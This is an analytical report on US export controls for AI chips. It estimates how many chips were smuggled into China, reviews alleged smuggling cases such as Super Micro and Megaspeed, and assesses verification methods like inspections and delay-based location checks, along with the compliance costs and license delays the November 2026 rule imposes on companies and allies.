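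Their method starts from the Chinese market. Journalists had counted the sellers who offered banned chips and asked some of them how many they sold. Multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells gives a total. Epoch AI, which borrowed this method, assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and between 204 and 12,000 chips a year for each. Values near the middle of these ranges give

75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips.

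Some buyers import chips without going through a market seller. Epoch assumes that sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises its estimate of the total to about 146,000. The weakest part of the estimate is the volume per seller, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom.

Epoch also made an estimate by adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025. These came to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Epoch then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The middle result was 530,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 700,000 from the market method. Combining the two gives about 660,000, which would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

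| Estimate | Period | Chips, middle value | Chips, 90% range | H100 equivalents, middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025, and Epoch took its market method from the same CNAS study. The main new evidence is Epoch's list of alleged diversions, which totals 282,000 H100 equivalents. Servers made by the American company Super Micro account for 141,000 of these, and Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. No prosecutor has charged Megaspeed, and if its chips turn out to be in a warehouse, the total will fall by almost 40 percent.

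The share of smuggling that investigators discover matters even more. Epoch assumes it is between 10 and 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its middle estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100 equivalents therefore corresponds to roughly 130,000 discovered ones, after discounting doubtful allegations. If those 130,000 were 10 percent of the total, the total would be 1.3 million; if they were 80 percent, it would be about 160,000. Nobody knows how chip smuggling compares with tax evasion, so the estimate supports "hundreds of thousands of chips" better than any particular number.

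These figures cover only chips that physically entered China. They leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

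| Case | Goods | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million reached China in a few weeks of 2025 | Taiwan, then a company elsewhere in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner charged in September 2026 |
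| Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | To China, Hong Kong and other places under false descriptions | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s delivered. Police stopped ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged in November 2025 |

The largest case involves people inside the supply chain, including Wally Liaw, who was a co-founder and senior executive of Super Micro. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that he and a manager in Taiwan directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers in its own name, and that the company had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded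 guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

The owner of Hao Global admitted to smuggling between October 2024 and May 2025, and his company received more than $50 million from China. A related complaint describes U.S. warehouses where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The two men charged over the relabeling had not been convicted when the department announced the case.

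The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the Earthmade case, which offers the most useful detail about order sizes. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports a purchase order of about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers, or 216 chips at the usual eight per server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips, so the whole alleged scheme needed only about 40 such orders. A packing list showed the 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, according to prosecutors, one of the conspirators emailed a Malaysian official that all of them had gone on to China.

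Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand recur in these cases. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes another alleged scheme to smuggle through Thailand. All three countries are now on BIS's list of five. The cases support that choice but don't show where smugglers will go next. There is also a case in Taiwan, a close partner where ordinary buyers don't need a license. Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 GPUs entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

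### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 GPUs

The suspicion against Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, rests on a subtraction. Epoch cites press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000.

Smuggling could explain the gap of 50,000 GPUs, but some of the chips could instead have been in transit or storage, at sites Nvidia didn't visit, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

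Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary for some of the chips in early 2026, at the request of the Federal Bureau of Investigation. They found server racks that seemed not to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. This account comes from an unnamed Indonesian official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official also claimed that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware probably went to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it continued to China, possibly by private jet. No government has confirmed this.

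Shipping records show that the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). The chips therefore seem to have reached Indonesia. They may still be there even though the police didn't find them in one place, but an innocent company should be able to say where they are.

Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that American authorities have so far announced no charges in the Megaspeed case. According to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed offenses over suspected false declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. The police are still investigating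 the company and six other people. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

### What an end-use check can establish

In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer and compare what they find with the seller's records. BIS usually sends an export control officer stationed in the region, or agents from the United States. Local officials often come along, as Singapore's police did at Megaspeed in June 2025. The visit doesn't happen if the host government refuses consent.

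The inspectors bring a list of serial numbers and look for the servers that carry them. They don't need to look at every one. Suppose a data center bought 1,250 servers and has sold 100 of them to a smuggler. If the inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing server is

1 − 0.92^30 = 92%.

If only one server is missing, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. A short visit can therefore detect a large diversion quite reliably, but not a small one, as long as the inspectors choose the numbers themselves and the servers they see are real.

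The Super Micro case shows how the second condition can fail. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up thousands of non-working "dummy" servers after the real ones had left for China. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes. In December the conspirators allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department visit, loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. A camera recorded them. Prosecutors say Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

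Switching on a few servers chosen at random and reading each GPU's electronic serial number would probably have exposed the dummies, whereas counting all the servers would not have. An electricity bill would probably have exposed them too, since they were standing in a warehouse, where no customer could have been using them.

Advance notice of an inspection makes deception easier. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who says she has no legal background, mainly criticizes the bill then before Congress for providing for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. She is right that an operator with two weeks' warning can bring in servers from elsewhere. But an American officer in Malaysia can seldom appear unannounced, because the host government has to agree. The best compromise may be for that government to give general consent in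 advance to visits on, say, 24 hours' notice, which would make its assurance useful.

Even a perfect inspection confirms only where the chips are that day, and the owner can ship the servers elsewhere the following week. Inspectors also can't tell who is using the servers over the network by looking at the machines, so they need the operator's customer records.

BIS also has few people for this work. In the early 2020s it had around ten officers stationed abroad and made somewhat more than a thousand checks a year across all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress gave the whole bureau about $191 million for fiscal year 2025, roughly a thirteenth of what the servers in the Super Micro case cost.

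Sellers have more staff near the goods, and some already inspect them. Epoch cites a broker's $120 million order for about 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia employees. The weakness of these inspections is that the seller loses a customer if its employees find a problem.

Rewards for whistleblowers could help BIS choose which buyers to visit. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needs House approval. Building and moving thousands of dummy servers takes many people, any of whom could have reported the scheme.

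### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted computer, called a landmark here, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

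If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. It could be in Singapore or Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. An answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if part of the connection used radio, which is about 50 percent faster than fiber, the limit would be only 600 kilometers.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near a landmark, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be congested or the cable may take a detour. A buyer with a poor connection would have to show where its chips are some other way.

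The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 300 kilometers from the Chinese city of Nanning, so an answer that reaches a landmark in Hanoi after 4 milliseconds could have come from a chip in either city. Officials would need faster answers or several landmarks on different sides.

The check fails if someone can copy the secret key out of the chip, because a small computer in Johor can then answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. Each chip should have its own key, so that a smuggler has to extract every key separately. The owner can also disconnect the chip. Officials then know that it has stopped responding, but not whether it is broken, switched off or in China. If 2 percent of a data center's 100,000 GPUs are not responding at any time for ordinary reasons, officials have 2,000 chips to account for, and a smuggler can hide a few hundred diverted ones among them.

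Location also says nothing about use. A GPU that answers promptly from Johor can be training a model for a company in Beijing.

Companies disagree publicly about whether the method is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on his account.

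Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence, and it shows that at least some form of tracking is feasible. Around the beginning of December 2026, the company announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this software can track where processors are for audits by the US government. It is harder to say whether the tracking would also work against an owner who wants to deceive it, and a sales requirement for neoclouds doesn't apply to a smuggler who buys through a real estate company.

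### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In early December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland. Both chambers still had to pass that bill and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

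In the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that sellers export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The passage she quotes has no exception for allies, so GPUs for Frankfurt would need a mechanism as well as GPUs for Johor. Chips already installed abroad would apparently need one only if their owner moved or sold them. Smugglers had probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips by the end of 2025, and officials can't use a rule for new exports to find them.

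The bill lets the department choose the mechanism, which could be signal delay, on-site inspections or statements by the company. A signed response from the chip is difficult to fake, so it is much stronger evidence than a company statement, which the people behind Janford Realtor would have signed even if it were false. The department must require reliable verification only as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the act takes effect, and the industry association has already called tracking potentially infeasible. A cautious department could therefore comply with paperwork and occasional visits.

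Sellers would also have to report credible information about diversion to the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Reports from sellers cost little and can cover every sale. But they depend on the seller noticing something odd, such as a customer who buys 5,000 GPUs but never asks for technical support, so they fail when the seller doesn't look or when its own employees take part. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that senior people gave false documents to their company's compliance team, which could then have reported in good faith that nothing was wrong.

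### Software that keeps small installations apart

The withdrawn 2026 draft would have exempted orders of up to 1,000 chips if the exporter monitored them and the buyer ran software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. Alper and Nellis's account doesn't describe the software, but the purpose is easy to see from the arithmetic of training. At 40 percent of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would need

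10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 2,500 × 10^12 × 0.4) = 100 million seconds,

or a little over three years, for a training run of 10^26 operations. Ten such installations working together would need about four months.

Software could prevent this by letting each GPU exchange data only with GPUs on an approved list, or by slowing all traffic that leaves the building. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection makes training much slower.

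However, the owner controls the machines and can try to delete or alter the software. A restriction in the chip's firmware, the built-in code that the manufacturer signs, would be harder to remove. The restrictions would also inconvenience honest buyers. A university that grows from 800 to 1,200 GPUs would need permission to connect them, and a technician who replaces a broken server would have to update the list.

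The restriction also matters little for work that doesn't need one big cluster. A company can run a finished model for millions of users on many separate groups of GPUs. 1,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs have a combined TPP of 60 million, five times what the November 2026 rule lets a data center rent to Chinese companies without a license. The draft's software would not have stopped a smuggler from shipping all 1,000 to Shenzhen, where they would still be useful.

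### Malaysia's permits and disclosures

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule lets customs officers investigate shipments without a permit as an offense under Malaysian law.

Smugglers won't apply for the permit. The Hao Global paperwork described GPUs as something else, and an officer who sees "computer parts" on a form has to open the box to find out that it contains GPUs. A permit rule is more useful against companies with something to lose, such as a freight forwarder that would rather refuse a suspicious job than risk prosecution.

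The disclosure duty that Malaysia announced in November 2026 lets officials compare a data center's GPU imports with its power use. If 50,000 recent GPUs, each drawing about 1,000 watts, were missing from a company's sites, those sites would draw up to 50 megawatts less than expected from its imports, not counting cooling. Officials can detect a gap of that size from the grid operator's meter readings without entering the buildings.

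Comparing power use with chip imports is a crude check, because GPUs draw much less power when they are idle. A data center that imports 10,000 GPUs and uses 70 percent of the expected power may be missing 3,000 of them, or it may have idle GPUs because it lacks customers. Officials can distinguish the two by asking the operator to run everything at full load for an hour. This test would also have exposed a warehouse full of dummies. It can't show whether a customer is Chinese, because power use doesn't depend on who is using the GPUs.

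How useful these reports are to the United States depends on how much Malaysia publishes or shares. Malaysia's trade ministry said on November 13, 2026, that it was working closely with Singapore and the United States against smuggling.

### Few large sites or many small orders

The 2026 draft would have placed the heaviest requirements on the largest installations, which are the easiest to watch. With two million GPUs at ten sites of 200,000 each, officials could visit every site monthly in 120 trips a year. If buyers ordered the same two million in lots of 1,000, visiting each lot once would take 2,000 trips, more than BIS used to make for all goods combined.

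Smugglers don't need large orders. The table converts the estimates of smuggled chips into orders at the draft's lowest threshold.

| Estimate | Chips | Orders of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 136 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 and 2025, low end | 211,000 | 211 |
| Epoch AI, middle value | 466,000 | 466 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1,086,000 | 1,086 |

About 230 orders a year would have been enough to reach Epoch's middle value. One Blackwell Ultra GPU equals about 2.5 H100s in speed on 8-bit numbers, which is how Epoch compares chips. If the orders were for Blackwell Ultras, about 260 in total would account for the whole estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents.

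BIS could visit 230 smugglers a year if it knew which buyers they were. If it didn't know, and one small order in ten were placed by smugglers, it would have to check 2,300 orders to find 230 of theirs. Random checks would still help against smugglers who order repeatedly. If officials inspect 5 percent of small orders and always recognize a missing shipment, a group that places 10 orders has a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of escaping detection. With 50 orders, the chance falls to 8 percent, or to 28 percent if good dummies deceive half of the inspectors.

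The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for more than 80 percent of the chips on Epoch's list, so the known cases don't show that most smuggling runs through small buyers. The buyer in the Super Micro case took about 80,000 GPUs, and Megaspeed imported 136,000. Small traders do exist, since one seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time from him. But he was describing sales inside China, and the same chips may have arrived there in a shipment of thousands. However, large schemes may be overrepresented on the list because investigators and journalists find them more interesting.

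Neither buyer would have reached the draft's highest threshold of 200,000. Both would have been in the middle range, where the draft called for government assurances or possible inspections, but only if BIS had added up their purchases. If it had looked at each order separately, the buyer in the Super Micro case could have taken its 80,000 GPUs in 80 exempt orders. So for catching smugglers, how officials count purchases matters more than where they set the top threshold.

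The best defense of the top threshold is that it addresses a different risk from smuggling. A site with 200,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs has the computing power of about 506,000 H100s by Epoch's measure, more than three quarters of what smugglers are thought to have moved into China in two years. The site's chips already work as one machine, whereas smuggled chips end up with many buyers. If a hostile government seized the site, the operator used it for something the United States fears, or a Chinese company rented it, the loss would come all at once, without any server leaving the building.

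This reply is convincing, but it changes what the inspectors should do there. The grid operator would notice if someone removed 200,000 GPUs from a building that draws hundreds of megawatts, so counting them every month achieves little. Officials would learn more from the customer list, the network logs and the guards' instructions. For small buyers, the main question is where the chips are, and there are too many buyers to send an officer to each. Checking location by signal delay suits them much better, because checking 1,000 chips in each of 2,000 places takes hardly more work than checking two million spread across ten.

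## What the controls cost companies, allies and American chip sellers

BIS has too few inspectors to watch every data center, so the November 2026 rule makes chip suppliers do much of the checking. A Taiwanese server maker that ships 2,000 GPUs to a data center in Stockholm has to ask whether the data center has Chinese customers, even if it has none and Sweden as a destination requires no license. Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" for companies from chip designers to cloud providers.

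### What the supplier has to find out

Under a note to section 744.24 of the EAR, BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers and to be able to give it to BIS, as National Law Review explains. The checks must show whether anyone in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Because a customer that trains models for a Chinese company also counts toward the limit, the supplier also needs to know something about whom the data center's customers work for. Even the data center may not have this information, since it normally can't see what its customers compute.

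The note requires information about the checks but doesn't expressly require a list of names. A data center operator could describe its procedure and state that no restricted company uses more than a certain number of GPUs. But the information has to be "sufficient", and BIS can decide afterward that it wasn't, so a cautious supplier will ask for more than the note requires.

If the data center refuses to answer or is unable to, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. An honest operator with poor records is therefore in the same position as one that is hiding a Chinese customer. The supplier can look for other evidence, such as an outside audit, or apply for a license. If it ships anyway, it has to explain later why it didn't know.

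A supplier that ships covered chips without a license must also tell the recipient in writing that renting out more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies would require permission from BIS, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. A hospital in Lyon that buys 16 Blackwell Ultra GPUs apparently gets this notice too, although its GPUs have a combined TPP of less than one million. The notice costs little, and it prevents recipients from claiming ignorance if they later rent out chips.

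The exemption for American companies in the five countries that BIS added to the license list requires monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that shipped a server on Monday, November 30, 2026, had to report it by Tuesday, December 1. A company that sells from several warehouses will need software that collects these details as it ships, because it won't have time to collect them afterward.

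BIS could use the reports to compare the number of GPUs that American companies say they have sent to Malaysia with the imports that data centers there will have to disclose to the Malaysian government.

### Who can do this cheaply

Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) already employ export lawyers and screen their customers. Most of the added cost is fixed, so it matters less to a company with many chips. For example, if a screening program costs $1 million a year and a GPU costs $35,000, a year of screening costs about as much as 29 GPUs.

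| GPUs in the data center | Price of the GPUs | Yearly screening cost as a share of this price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $35 million | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | $350 million | 0.29% |
| 100,000 | $3.5 billion | 0.03% |

The cost of checking customers will vary with who they are. A data center that rents all its capacity to three banks can check them in a week. One that sells GPU time by the hour to anyone with a credit card has thousands of customers. Most are too small to matter, but the data center must make sure that a single Chinese company isn't using twenty of the accounts.

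Resellers have the hardest task. A broker may rent 3,000 GPUs from a data center and divide them among customers whose names it regards as its main asset. The law firm Katten warns that an opaque reseller can trigger a license requirement even in an allied country. It advises data centers to prohibit restricted uses and resale in their contracts, reserve the right to audit and cut off customers, and track how much computing power each group of related customers uses across linked sites. A small data center that depends on one broker for half its income may not be able to impose these terms.

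The simplest solution for a small operator is to turn away all brokers and any customer connected to China. The operator loses some lawful business, since restricted companies may still rent up to about 200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, but it saves the cost of checking who is under the limit, and its suppliers will ask fewer questions.

The controls also create a risk for lenders, because a data center that loses its right to buy new chips may be unable to repay its loans. Katten therefore advises banks to examine export controls before they lend and to treat violations as a possible default. If a bank charged an extra quarter of a percentage point for this risk on a $3 billion loan, the borrower would pay $7.5 million more a year, even if it had no Chinese customers.

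### Customer confidentiality and local law

A data center's customers may have good reasons to keep their names secret. A defense ministry may not want a foreign server maker to know where it runs its models, and a drug company may not want anyone to know that it has rented 5,000 GPUs. The supplier may also compete with the data center for the same customers. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and certify to the supplier only whether restricted companies exceed the limit. Companies could usefully ask BIS whether it would accept that certificate as sufficient.

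Privacy law applies when the owner behind a customer is a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company pass on personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. An American export rule doesn't qualify, so a data center in Stockholm needs another justification, such as a legitimate interest in receiving its chips. It also needs a lawful way to send the data abroad. The supplier can't always look up the owner on its own, because the EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022.

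Other laws affect companies that refuse to serve Chinese customers. Germany prohibits its residents from making declarations that join a boycott of another country. The ban has exceptions, but a contract that excludes all Chinese companies would probably be riskier than one that limits them to the American threshold. China allows its companies to sue those who carry out foreign restrictions that it considers discriminatory. A German operator with a subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore face a lawsuit in a Chinese court for obeying the American rule in Frankfurt.

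These conflicts make compliance slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The delay and expense fall mostly on companies outside the United States, which have to satisfy two legal systems at once.

### The deadline of February 17, 2027

Data centers that already provided restricted companies with more than the permitted computing power must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19, 2026) to continue. An operator that applies in good time can still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to issue the license.

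Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, according to Morrison Foerster. This leaves BIS 29 days to review the comments and revise the rule before the deadline. Operators have to act on the current text, even where it contradicts itself. One passage exempts computing power for commercial recommender systems if the supplier reports it. But Katten points out that another passage lets operators serving such systems continue for 90 days, after which they need a license. A Malaysian data center that runs video recommendations for a Chinese company would be foolish to rely on the exemption without asking BIS first.

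An operator that doesn't expect a license in time has to reduce its service or end it. Suppose it rents 5,000 GPUs to a Chinese company at $3 an hour. The contract is worth

5,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours = $131 million a year.

The operator loses this income only until it finds other customers, which may not take long while GPUs are scarce. It may also have to return prepayments or pay damages, unless the contract allows it to stop service when the law changes. The disruption could be worse for the Chinese company, which would have to move its data and find computing power elsewhere at the same time as other companies in its position.

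Suppliers got a shorter transition. According to WilmerHale, shipments already under way when BIS published the rule could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, by December 19. An order still in a factory in Taiwan on November 19 didn't qualify.

### Waiting for a license

US rules give officials 90 days to decide on a license application or refer a dispute about it to the president. The clock stops in several situations, including a request for government-to-government assurances, so the time a foreign ministry needs to answer doesn't count toward the 90 days.

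BIS handled almost 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023 and took an average of 38 days on each. Delays were much worse in the summer of 2025. Reuters reported that August that thousands of applications were stuck, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Both reports predate the November 2026 rule and cover all controlled goods, so they don't show how long AI chip applications take today. If most applications are routine, an average is also a poor guide to how long a billion-dollar chip order would take, because several departments will want to examine it.

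The rule has probably made the problem worse. It creates many new license applications, and those for existing services all have the same deadline. Unless BIS hires more licensing officers, its current ones will have to divide their time among these applications and those for every other controlled product.

A hypothetical order for $4 billion of chips illustrates what a delay can cost. The buyer has paid for the chips in advance and spent another $2 billion on the building, and its capital costs 10 percent a year. It expects to earn $7 billion by renting out the chips over their lifetime, but rental prices fall 20 percent a year as better chips appear.

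| Cost to the buyer | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tied up in the chips | $33 million | $200 million |
| Capital tied up in the empty building | $17 million | $100 million |
| Lower rental prices | $130 million | $740 million |
| Total | $180 million | $1.04 billion |

The first line is simple interest, for example

$4 billion × 10% × 6 ÷ 12 = $200 million.

The third line assumes that prices fall 20 percent a year, so a GPU that starts work six months late earns 10.6 percent less in every hour of its life (0.8^0.5 = 0.894). Falling prices cost the buyer more than interest in this example, though that depends on the 20 percent assumption. If prices stay level because GPUs are scarce, the six-month delay costs $300 million. The buyer may recover part of the loss if the supplier lets it switch to a newer chip.

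Most buyers wouldn't pay the whole price in advance. If they pay on delivery, the first line no longer applies, but the supplier has $4 billion of servers that it can't ship. It will probably sell them to someone who doesn't need a license, and the first buyer will have to wait for new ones after its license arrives. A one-month delay at BIS can therefore delay delivery by several months.

A buyer may therefore be better off with a fixed wait of three months than with one that could last anywhere from one to six months. If it knows the date, it can order the chips and borrow later, and build more slowly.

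### What negotiation between governments adds

G42 and Humain waited six months after the May 2025 understandings for their first approvals, even though both are state-backed and the president had visited their countries. A private company in Portugal whose project has no attention from heads of government is unlikely to get approval faster.

Officials time negotiations around political events. They may want to announce an agreement at a summit four months away, and new ministers may want to start again after an election. The company bears the cost of the delay, though it has no part in the decision.

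An unrelated dispute between governments can also delay or block a chip purchase. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because of the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. If a Brazilian company had then needed an assurance from its government to buy chips, Brazilian ministers might have refused to give it, or American officials might have withheld the chips to increase the pressure. Such a dispute could affect Brazilian buyers even if their government had no formal role, because BIS may consider foreign policy when it reviews their applications.

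Buyers with connections in government have an advantage. G42 is close to the UAE's leadership, so it doesn't have to persuade its government that its chips matter. A start-up would have to make that case, and its government may prefer to negotiate for a national champion. QAI and the American operators take up Qatar's whole limit, so a private Qatari company would apparently have to rent from one of them or seek chips outside the agreement.

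A supplier's access to officials can also matter. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed stopped and went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials. This order of events doesn't prove that the contacts caused the transfer, but few suppliers have such access.

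In return for these costs, a buyer may get an agreement that covers years of purchases. Suppose negotiations take six months and the buyer can then import chips freely. Without the agreement, it needs a license for each order, and each license takes two months. The agreement saves time from the fourth order onward, and with ten orders the buyer waits six months instead of 20. The saving would be smaller if the buyer could apply for several licenses at once.

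The agreement may be even more valuable as security for a loan. If it permits 100,000 chips through 2028, a bank can finance a building for all of them, whereas under separate licenses the bank knows only that the first 10,000 will arrive.

But a settled agreement still depends on the US government keeping to it. G42's approval will expire in April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and BIS can change its regulations without waiting for comments. A buyer would be better off if the agreement promised compensation, or at least delivery of chips already paid for. The matching investment a buyer promises to make in the United States may also outlast the permission it was meant to secure, because the buyer can't move a data center out of Texas after its license expires.

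### How other governments have responded

Allied governments never had an official text of the 2026 draft to respond to. France and Germany would have had more reason to object than in 2025, since the AI Diffusion Rule exempted their companies and no such exemption appears in accounts of the draft. European Commission officials had wanted unlimited access for all EU countries even under the earlier rule. Judging by their 2025 statements, they would very likely have disliked a worldwide license requirement.

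Most close allies have less reason to object to the November rule than to the draft. Katten calls it "good news" for data centers in allied countries that they can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. These data centers have to answer questions and monitor their Chinese business, whereas under the draft their governments might have had to negotiate.

Unlike chip designers in other partner countries, Israeli ones can't qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight expects those without BIS approval to "immediately experience disruption". An Israeli designer with a finished product may have to wait for BIS approval while competitors in Germany or South Korea use the factory.

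Singapore and Malaysia lost more, because their own companies now need a license for every order. Singapore still responded by offering to cooperate. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister had announced a requirement to disclose GPU imports, according to The Vanguard USA. The requirement was therefore not a response to the rule, although Malaysian officials may have expected a similar rule.

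Such cooperation is weak evidence that the two governments agree with the rule, because a minister who wants licenses for local companies has little to gain from a public quarrel with BIS. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that American agencies had ignored its requests for help, which is probably closer to what officials say in private. Governments can still submit formal comments until January 19, 2027.

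### Whether buyers could turn to Huawei

Opponents of strict terms often warn that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States makes its chips too hard to get. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are the main Chinese alternative. For the warning to come true, Huawei would have to make good enough chips, have some left over for export, and find buyers willing to risk trouble with Washington.

The available figures are mostly from 2025, and they were not encouraging for such buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Outside analysts put the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, at about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about

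780 × 16 = 12,500,

somewhat less than an H100. The whole year's production would have come to at most

200,000 × 12,500 = 2.5 billion TPP.

The November 2025 approval for G42 alone was for 2.1 billion. If Huawei had sent all its chips to Abu Dhabi, it could have replaced the American chips approved for G42 and had a few left over.

Kessler had an interest in giving a low estimate, because a weak Huawei makes the controls look successful. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. These would have a total TPP of 7.5 billion, equal to 125,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. That is less than half of Qatar's limit if Qatar bought chips that powerful. Huawei may also make fewer than planned, because it depends on Chinese factories that can't buy the best equipment.

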